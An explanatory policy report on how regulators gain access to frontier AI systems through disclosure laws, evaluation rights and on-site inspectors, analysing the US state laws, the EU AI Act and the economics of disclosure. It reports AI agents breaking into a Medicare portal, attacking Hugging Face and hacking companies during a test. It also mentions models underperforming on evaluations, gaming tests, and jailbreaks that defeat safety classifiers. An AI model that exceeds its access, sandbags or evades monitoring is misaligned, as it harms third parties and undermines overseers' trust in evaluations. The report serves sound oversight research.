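# How regulators gain access to proprietary AI systems: disclosure, inspectors and evaluation rights

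## The information gap between regulators and AI developers

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI systems and know far more about them than regulators do. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party knows things that are relevant to the other's decisions but that the other cannot observe. Governments have three main ways to narrow the gap. They can require developers to report what they know (mandatory disclosure), secure a right to test the models and examine the surrounding documents and systems, and place technical staff inside the companies. Bank and nuclear supervisors have used versions of all three for decades, but the oldest arrangements in AI date only from about 2023.

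Regulators lack information about AI systems partly because companies keep it secret and partly because nobody has it yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research by an international panel of scientists, distinguishes information asymmetries from gaps in scientific understanding, and predicts that the asymmetries will persist even if researchers close the gaps. Nobody, inside a company or out, can yet reliably explain why a model gives a particular answer. But only the company knows what data it trained the model on, what safety problems arose during development, and how the model did on unpublished tests.

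### What a customer can see

The core of an AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers, which then determine how the model responds to a user's text. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps this file, and everyone else sends text to an interface the developer controls and gets the model's output back. The main commercial models of OpenAI and Anthropic work this way.

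A regulator can open an account like any other customer and use it to try prompts, measure how often the model refuses dangerous requests, and rerun published tests. Its staff can also read the system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and safeguards. A good deal of useful outside research needs no more access than this. But a customer sees the combined behavior of the model and its safeguards, and often cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model's training or from a separate filter, or how the model would act without either. Results on the prompts tested are also a poor guide to how the model will respond to others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of researchers who got past safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

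Regulators also cannot buy access to a model that is not on sale. In spring 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which had set off a debate about AI and cybersecurity, to selected technology partners and security companies. By May the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about the model and still had no hands-on access to it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

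### What only the developer holds

- The weights, and with them the ability to look at the model's internal computation, retrain it, or strip out its safeguards to see what lies underneath.
- The training data and the code that processed it. Developers have respectable reasons for keeping these back (competitors, security), though silence can also hide the use of copyrighted material. The data matters for safety because a developer who filters it can keep a model from learning, say, how to make a biological weapon, and an outsider who cannot see the data cannot check whether the developer did so.
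- Checkpoints, which are saved copies from earlier stages of training, and unreleased variants. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe "helpful-only" versions, which companies use in their own research and which comply with any request.
- Results of internal tests, including problems that the developer later patched.
- Logs of what customers, and the developer's own AI agents, have done with the models.
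- Security practice: who can reach the weights, what monitoring runs, who reads the alerts.
- Models in use only inside the company. These can be more capable than anything on public sale.

In *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), the NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, added a company's process for deciding to design, test, modify and deploy a system.

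Handing all of this over would not make regulators equal to developers. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026), a study of lawsuits over automated systems, lists seven things that developers have and their opponents lack: models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. The first four are not much use without the last three. In autumn 2026, OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of its own data for signs of misbehaving agents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day and with some 7,000 dedicated processors, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A regulator given the same data would struggle to search it. Outsiders also cannot rebuild a leading model to check the developer's account of it, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

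According to Cen and colleagues, different kinds of access can partly substitute for one another. Someone without a model's weights may get equivalent information from many queries, enough computing power and the user logs.

### Four kinds of gap

The items on that list are hidden in different ways, and it helps to sort them by who knows what.

Developers sometimes know facts that they have not disclosed. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps on its own, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, but the government did not know of it until about four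 weeks later. On 10 September, the company told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, in a message to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first.

Other gaps concern conduct that a regulator cannot observe, such as whether engineers follow the written procedure and how long they let an agent run before anyone checks its work. Kwon and Casper point out that a public release generates information whether or not the developer wants it to, because users complain, academics run studies, journalists write about the product and competitors analyse it. Use inside the company produces none of this. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found no governance of such internal deployment, though California and New York have since passed laws that touch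 on it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Customers could not have found them because they never use the monitoring systems.

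Even developers do not know some facts about a model until someone tests it. They cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do, and they do not know every weakness in their safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers. The testers' findings included universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that defeat the safeguards whatever the request is about. Neither company could have disclosed these earlier, because neither knew of them. Charnock and colleagues note that the companies then used the findings to strengthen the filters.

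Finally, a regulator may not know that there is anything to ask about. The agent in the Medicare case was meant to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in one Australian state. No official would have thought to ask OpenAI whether such a task had led to a break-in, and Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. Joe Kwon (no relation) and Casper describe the same problem in legislation. A bill in the US Congress would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights from developers, but officials would first have to know which company to approach and what to ask about, and they would have no sign of a model used only inside a company.

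Courts have dealt with this information gap for longer than AI regulators have. Defendants have repeatedly asked for the source code of TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a DNA sample came from a given person, and Cen and colleagues found that judges refused to order disclosure in 21 of 24 cases. A New Jersey court ordered it in 2021, in a case where the defence could point to another program of the same kind, whose code contained a damaging design choice that its documentation did not reveal. That code was available only because another judge had ordered its disclosure. Cen and colleagues call this a Catch-22, because one needs the information to justify asking for it.

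### Which remedy fits which gap

Disclosure suits facts that the developer already has. A duty to notify a named office within a few days of discovery would have removed most of OpenAI's four-week delay, and the news would not have sat in a public inbox until it was checked the next day. But because such a duty begins only at discovery, it would not have shortened the time before OpenAI noticed the break-in. The email came 83 days after the break-in, and about 54 of those days had passed by the time OpenAI is known to have documented the incident. OpenAI found it while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in a separate incident.

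The recipient of a disclosure also gets the sender's account of events. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. But the statement it published on 28 September, as relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), included credentials among the things the model retrieved. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a later review or a different meaning of "credentials", but Services Australia could not have settled the matter from the email.

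Evaluation access is the natural remedy when nobody yet has the facts a regulator needs, because testers can produce new information, while a reporting duty only transfers what is already known. A developer can comply fully with a disclosure law even if it never runs the experiments that might reveal a risk. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, draw on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to argue that firms shape which risk research happens, as well as who sees the results.

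Tests also have weaknesses, including that they cover only what someone thought to test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models underperformed during evaluation. It also describes a study in which researchers tuned models to sound warmer. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, with errors such as unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

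Staff on site are the best candidate for closing the two remaining gaps: how developers behave in practice, and what regulators don't know to ask. Someone who works among the engineers can compare the written procedure with what happens just before a release, and can come across things that no questionnaire would have covered. Kwon and Casper cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose inspectors work at the plants with live access to monitoring data. In AI, the argument still rests mostly on analogies like this. Rein's three weeks at Anthropic are encouraging, but he was a guest and examined only a subset of the systems. Anthropic probably hadn't known about what he found either, so his findings support testing as much as they support on-site presence.

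*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) raises an objection to all three remedies, arguing that it is a mistake to treat the whole problem as one of information. It argues that disclosure can remove commercial secrecy but cannot close the gap between what the systems can do and what their overseers can assess, and that the usual remedies become much less effective once a model can game its evaluations. It also argues that regulators mostly know enough to hold a credible conversation with developers, but not enough to build a system. This seems right as a warning about the future, and it already applies to on-site staff, since an inspector who cannot follow the training code will learn little from being there. In the Medicare case, however, the agency lacked news of the breach rather than the expertise to assess it. Jason Kwon himself called the breach "not super-sophisticated",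 and the agency's own security team confirmed the vulnerability within five days of the email.

### Who does the examining

Three sorts of outsider examine AI models, and press reports often run them together.

| | Regulator | Government testing institute | Independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute (AISI); US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | METR |
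| Power to compel access | Yes, within the limits of its statute | None; relies on agreements | None; relies on the developer's consent |
| Who pays | The public | The public | Donors or clients, who may include the developer |
| Duty to report | To the legislature and the courts, under its statute | To its own government | Whatever its contract or its own policy lays down |

The last two rows affect what happens after a bad result. A regulator that finds a breach of the law can act on it. An institute can tell ministers and the developer, but it may not be invited to test the next model. An independent evaluator may have signed a confidentiality agreement, and if the developer is its client, an unwelcome finding puts its income at risk as well as its access.

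Legal power and access do not always go together. In May 2026 Britain's AISI, which cannot compel developers to give it access, had tested Claude Mythos Preview, while the European Commission, which is responsible for enforcing the AI Act, was still in talks. But AISI's position was less secure than it looked. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until US agencies had tested them, and Anthropic did not supply Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which relays reporting by Politico.

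### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which removes a large part of the problem. A regulator, university or hobbyist with enough hardware can run an open-weight model without permission, examine its internal computation, retrain it and test it for as long as they like. The developer can't cut off access or replace the model without notice partway through. Closing the third kind of gap, facts that can't be known without testing, then takes only skill and money.

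Releasing a model's weights narrows the other gaps much less. The weights do not come with the training data, internal test results or abandoned checkpoints, and a regulator cannot learn from them how the company guards its systems or what stronger models it runs in-house. Release even makes information about usage scarcer. The developer of a closed-weight model holds logs of how people use it, which a regulator might one day demand, but copies of an open model run on other people's machines and nobody holds a complete record.

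Openness also makes it harder to act on test results. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* observes that users can modify open models, sometimes easily, to undo their refusals, and that a developer may be unable to withdraw a model if it discovers a dangerous capability after release. This is a reason to examine open models before release, while only the developer has the weights. At that stage, outsiders need the same permission or legal power to examine them as they would for a closed model.

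## Mandatory disclosure: what developers must report, and to whom

In economic theory, sellers who know how good their products are should not need a law to make them disclose it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Buyers assume the worst about a seller who stays silent, so any seller whose product is better than that will disclose its quality. If this held for AI, regulators could wait for developers to volunteer the information.

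### Why silence should give a developer away

Suppose three AI developers have models with risk scores of 2, 5 and 8, where a higher score means more danger. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. The regulator knows the three scores but not which developer has which, so it assigns every developer that doesn't disclose its score the average score of that group.

If three developers have danger scores of 2, 5 and 8, the regulator may assume that each silent developer has the average score of the silent group. When none of them publishes, that average is 5. This makes the developer with the 2 look more dangerous than it is, so it publishes its score. The average of the other two is 6.5, which overstates the danger of the developer with the 5, so that developer publishes as well. The regulator then knows that the last developer's score is 8 without having received any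 documents from it. Economists call this process unraveling.

Disclosure depends on the regulator being able to penalize developers that withhold information. A buyer can penalize a secretive seller by offering a lower price. A regulator could do it by delaying approval or inspecting secretive developers more often, but the American state laws described below don't let officials hold back a model because the developer's risk report lacks detail.

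Unraveling also stops early if a developer can plausibly say that it never ran the test. Suppose half of all developers have not tested, their true scores average 5 like everyone else's, and the regulator can't tell an untested developer from one hiding its score. Developers that tested and got a 2 or a 5 still publish. The silent group then has three untested developers for every one hiding an 8, so its average is 5.75. A developer with an 8 stays silent because the regulator will assume a score of 5.75. Ronald Dye added this possibility to the theory in 1985, using company managers who may or may not have information about their firm's value.

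Publishing also takes staff time and may reveal secrets to competitors. Suppose these burdens are as bad for a developer as two extra points of perceived risk. The developer with the 2 still publishes, because its rating improves by three points. The developer with the 5 would improve its rating by only a point and a half, so it stays silent, and the regulator cannot tell it from the developer with the 8. Even without these burdens, a firm with a good product may prefer silence. In a model by the economist V. Joseph Hotz, better-informed customers can become more sensitive to price, which sets off a price war.

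Finally, if nobody can check the scores, all three developers can report a 2 whatever their real results, and the regulator learns nothing. This is probably the most serious failure of disclosure in AI. The developer chooses the tests, runs them on versions of the model that outsiders cannot use, and decides how hard to try to elicit a dangerous ability before recording that the model lacks it.

### How a duty to report can discourage testing

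A law that requires developers to hand over their test results makes it safer for them not to test. If everyone obeys the law, a developer that reports nothing must not have tested, so the regulator gives it the average rating of 5. A developer that has not yet tested can also expect a 5, on average, if it does test, so paying for a test brings it no benefit.

Without the law, the same developer could publish a 2 or a 5 and withhold an 8. In the example where half of developers have tested, testing lowers its expected rating from 5.75 to 4.25 because it can hide a bad result.

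Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, described a paradox in which a seller fails to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, weighed two effects of a mandate. A mandate is plainly better for information that firms already hold, because consumers can use it. But firms gather more information about risks when they may keep quiet about what they find, so society could be better off under the voluntary rule. They found the same where a firm pays for harm only if it was negligent. Under strict liability, where a firm pays regardless of fault, the two rules are equivalent because the firm no longer cares what consumers know about the risk. This result would not settle the question for AI, because a developer might be unable to pay for the largest harms that legislators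 have in mind.

The literature on disclosure is divided. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers. The answer depends partly on whether the information only gives someone advance knowledge or lets them make the product more valuable. Safety tests look like the second kind, because a developer that finds a weakness can fix it, so too little testing seems the bigger worry. The size of the effect in AI is unknown. Developers have commercial reasons to measure how well a model writes code, but fewer to measure how well it helps someone make a pathogen.

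The usual remedy is to require the test as well as the report. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act does this directly. It obliges providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The American state laws do it indirectly. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe, and the state can penalize it for breaking that framework. So the developer has a duty to test, but it sets the terms of that duty itself. It must also regularly send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from models it uses in-house. If it made no assessment in a given quarter, it has nothing to summarize, and it has broken the law only if its framework promised one.

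### The laws in outline

Three American states have passed nearly the same statute. California was first, with SB 53 in September 2025 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). New York followed with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final, amended version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes how the amendment brought the act's key definitions closer to California's. Illinois passed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the summer of 2026.

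Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm analysis, calls the California, New York and Illinois laws together a de facto national standard, since the leading developers operate in all three states. But the New York and Illinois duties do not start until 1 January 2027, and Illinois gives developers another year to produce a framework and an audit. Through the end of 2026, only California's law and the EU's are in force.

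All three states cover "frontier models", which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Article 53 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds duties for those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk at a lower threshold, when training used more than 10^25 operations, regardless of the provider's revenue.

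| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act with Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Size of model | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Article 55: presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency; also the Attorney General for incidents | EU AI Office |
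| Confidential reports | Summary of internal-use risk assessments, every three months by default | Same | Same | Model Report at release, with updates |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

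The penalties in the three states apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report incidents, but the statutes set no fine if it doesn't. California's maximum penalty per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. New York adds $1,000 for each day that a large developer goes without registering, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

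### Public reports and confidential ones

Large developers in the three states must publish two documents. One is a framework that explains, under ten headings, how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, secures unreleased weights, uses outside assessors and manages its own use of its models. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage because a model assists with weapons, commits certain crimes unsupervised or escapes control. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

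The California and New York frameworks share the same ten headings, but New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two frameworks identical, but the difference in wording could matter in court.

The other public document is a transparency report, which developers must publish whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need to include only basic product information, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card with the same content meets the requirement. Illinois also requires the summaries in machine-readable form.

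Developers give state officials no fuller account of a released model than they give the public. They also give officials a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the state in writing, but in New York the office has to agree. Both these summaries and incident reports are exempt from public-records requests.

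In the EU, developers disclose more to the regulator than to the public. Signatories to the Code of Practice, a voluntary route to complying with the AI Act, commit to sending the AI Office a Model Report for each model with systemic risk. The report describes the model's capabilities, gives detailed evaluation results and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable, while the public gets a summary of it at most. Article 53 of the Act also requires providers to keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office and to publish a summary of their training data. The AI Office has separate powers to request information.

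Academics, journalists and rival companies can scrutinize a public report, and some of them know more about AI than the staff of an emergency-management office. But a developer will put less into a document that competitors can read. The state laws let developers redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

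The three states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This helps with the verification problem, because a developer that knowingly understates a risk could now be penalized. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, so a developer can still lawfully run a weak test and report the result honestly.

### Regular reports and incident reports

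Developers submit quarterly summaries whether or not anything has gone wrong, which gives officials some idea of how the systems normally operate. Incident reports come faster but depend on the developer noticing the event and deciding that it meets the definition of an incident.

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) contrasts California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents with the 72 hours allowed in New York and Illinois. California's period starts when the developer discovers the incident. New York's can start with a formal determination or when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief, according to the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026). The second trigger makes it harder to put off the deadline by keeping an internal investigation open. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate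 authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The EU Code sets its deadlines by the type of harm, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 for the least urgent cases.

The definition of a reportable event probably matters more than any of these deadlines. A "critical safety incident" in the three states is one of four things:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
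- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

SB 53 was already in force at the time of the Medicare break-in. Its 15-day reporting deadline, counted from the date by which OpenAI had documented the intrusion, would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before the company emailed Services Australia. But OpenAI probably did not have to report the break-in under SB 53, because it caused no known death or injury and far less than a billion dollars in damage. It would have qualified only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI's monitoring in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. Even a required report would have gone to an emergency office in California.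 SB 53 lets that office forward reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments.

The public hears about incidents later and in less detail. California's first anonymized summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's follows in 2028 and Illinois' in 2029.

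### Models that are never released

Most of these duties begin when a developer provides a model to someone outside the company. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper examined how 2025 laws and bills treat models that stay inside the company, and found gaps in scope, timing and what regulators can know.

The California and New York laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that only employees use doesn't require a transparency report. The developer's framework must still cover internal use, and the developer must review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of users, the hours of operation or how far the company relies on the results. Illinois legislators later kept the phrase without defining it.

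It is unclear whether the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models cover models used only in-house. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", but those rules refer to placing models on the market. Kwon and Casper cite Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. They think this covers most in-house models, because a company usually has to connect a model to tools and data before it is much use. On their reading, an exemption for systems built solely for scientific research would not extend to AI that speeds up commercial model development. Their reading is plausible but untested, and recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but do not create duties.

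Disclosures can quickly go out of date because internal models change continuously. A released model has versions, partly because customers dislike unexpected changes, but a company can retrain its in-house model every day and keep connecting it to new tools. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a developer assesses in January and modifies daily through February. By March it may be able to do far more than it could at the assessment, even though no single change was big enough to require a new disclosure under the developer's own criteria. The quarterly summary then describes an earlier version of the system. The EU Code comes closer to addressing this because it requires an updated Model Report when capabilities change materially, and it lists new tools and extra computing power during use as possible triggers. But the provider still decides which changes are material, and it can judge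 each small change separately.

Even when every developer files on time, state officials receive summaries without the underlying test data or logs, and they have no independent technical means of checking those summaries. New York's register lists the covered companies, their owners and their contacts, but not the models they run in-house, and California has no register.

Kwon and Casper argue that the EU's AI Office would mainly see a company's high-level safety framework, because the detailed Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market. This is in tension with their use of Recital 97, because if building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the Model Report would seem to be due then too. The AI Office could settle this with brief guidance.

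One possible fix is to replace "extensive" use with a test of what the system does, such as whether the company relies on the system's work or runs it with weakened safeguards. This addresses the concern well, but it again depends on the developer's own account. A threshold for the total computing power spent running a model would be easier to check, though some heavily used models are harmless and some dangerous ones may need very little computing power.

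Illinois has since added an audit requirement that the paper did not find in any of the laws it studied. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the framework and reporting rules, including those on internal use. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, if necessary only on the company's premises, but the state receives a redacted copy of the audit report, so the auditor will know more about the developer than the regulator does. The audit is also limited because it tests the company against its own framework, which may be weak. And an annual audit is no quicker than a quarterly summary at detecting day-to-day changes in a system.

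### How whistleblowers can expose omissions

An incomplete report looks much like a complete one. Suppose a developer runs six tests of whether its model helps with biological weapons, the model fails one, and the transparency report summarizes only the other five. A regulator reading the report has no reason to ask about a sixth test, but the employee who ran it knows the report is incomplete. That employee can also contradict a company that hides a bad result by claiming it never tested the model.

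California's law bars AI developers from retaliating against employees who report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with power to investigate, and from using contracts or policies to prevent such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the disclosure law. The second ground is useful for reporting omissions, because the employee doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous and needs only good reason to think that the published account is misleading or that the company skipped a test it promised in its framework.

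Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and show the reports to directors and officers every quarter, but not show a report to anyone it accuses. This makes it harder for senior managers to claim later that they weren't told.

If a dispute reaches court, the employee must show that the protected disclosure probably contributed to the company's action against them, such as a dismissal. The company must then prove, to the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. A successful employee can recover legal fees, and a judge can order temporary protection while the case continues.

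Illinois has copied the duties but not these court rules, so an employee there would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act for a remedy. Illinois's AI law also seems to contain a drafting error, since the clause that exempts employees' reports from public-records requests refers to Section 30, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. The RAISE Act contains no whistleblower provisions. Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to reports of breaches.

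The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds the missing result must rely on general employment law, and a visiting evaluator is not an employee. Kwon and Casper add that insiders must recognize a problem, understand that it matters legally, and accept a risk to their careers that no statute removes. This is especially difficult with secret internal models, where very few people may know enough to speak. If a developer divides its testing among several teams, nobody may both know the sixth result and read the report closely enough to notice that it is missing.

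## How well disclosure rules have worked

A disclosure law is useful only if companies file what it requires, the filings are accurate and detailed enough to use, and somebody acts on them. Most laws aimed at AI developers are too new to judge on all three counts. California's took effect only in January 2026, and outsiders cannot count the quarterly summaries developers have sent to the state, because the summaries are exempt from public-records requests. The closest thing to a completed test involves much simpler AI, the software employers use to screen job applicants.

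### New York City's law on hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use an automated hiring tool to have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. They must post a summary of the audit on their websites and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the rate at which the tool selects people of one race or sex by the rate for the most favored group. If the tool recommends 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law doesn't require employers to stop using a tool with a low ratio.

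For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices to candidates at 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of 19 audits published anywhere in the law's first six months.

Wright and colleagues could not show that companies were widely breaking the law, although it looks that way. A company with no audit on its website might not use a hiring tool, might use one that it considers outside the law, or might be breaking the law, and an outsider can't tell which. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if its score counts for more than any other factor or can overrule a human's conclusion. An employer can therefore decide that its recruiters give the score no more weight than the interview, and nobody outside the company can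 check whether that is true.

Nearly all the audits that the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a ratio of 0.6 also had good reason to decide that the law didn't cover it. Publishing the number would help anyone suing the employer for discrimination, while penalties for a first violation start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026). In the theory of unraveling, buyers treat silence as a bad sign, but job applicants couldn't do that here because many of the silent employers probably had nothing to disclose.

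The audits are also uneven. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors can sometimes use data from other employers that use the same tool, which may reveal little about how it treats this employer's applicants. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) reviewed published audits and raised concerns about the reliability of the data and how well the audits covered different demographic groups. Their company sells auditing software, so they have an interest in stricter rules, but their concerns are consistent with the law's wording.

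In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Applicants rarely know that software has rejected them, and when the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters did not reach the right department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

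Frontier AI developers have less room to claim that a law doesn't apply to them, because the thresholds for computing power and revenue are numerical and only a few companies are near them. But these companies still decide whether internal use of a model is "extensive" and whether an event is a "critical safety incident". If California receives no incident reports in a year, that could mean that nothing happened or that developers decided what happened didn't qualify.

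### What developers publish about their models

The longest-running measure of how much AI developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled since 2023 by a team led from Stanford University. The researchers score each company on 100 indicators, which cover how it built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave 13 companies an average score of 40.69, down from 58 the year before and close to the first edition's 37. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and the use and effects of their models after release.

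Some of this fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the researchers made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time. Two of the newcomers, xAI and Midjourney, came last with 14 points each. Without them the average would be about 45, still well below 58. Among the companies scored before, Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Separating greater secrecy from stricter scoring would require rescoring the 2024 disclosures on the 2025 indicators.

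IBM scored 95, so a developer can evidently disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM and the other high scorers sell mostly to other companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these five have reason to avoid a low score but little reason to seek a high one. Companies that wrote their own transparency reports for the index scored considerably better, so the scores partly measure how much effort a company put into taking part.

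The index works better as a baseline for the new laws than as a test of them. The researchers collected the data before California's law took effect, and most of what they scored was voluntary. They also give credit for disclosures they usually cannot check. A developer could obey the American state laws and still score badly, because those laws don't require developers to disclose information about training data or computing power.

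EU law requires AI providers to publish a summary of their training data, but the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act only since 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence yet on how well providers comply. By 1 September the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, ABC Color reported in *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026).

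### The Medicare breach

OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare break-in on 10 September 2026, at least 29 days after documenting it. Probably no law required OpenAI to tell the agency sooner, or at all.

The break-in probably did not meet California's definition of a critical safety incident. The New York and Illinois laws, which are not yet in force, use the same definition. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it. Australia had no comparable law, and its government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. Australia's general data-breach rules require the organization that holds the personal information to give notice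 of a breach. If anyone had to report, it was Services Australia, which did not know about the breach.

The case shows how long a developer may take to disclose an incident when it sets its own deadline. OpenAI later apologized and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. Google was slower. Fischer and Presta write that it waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

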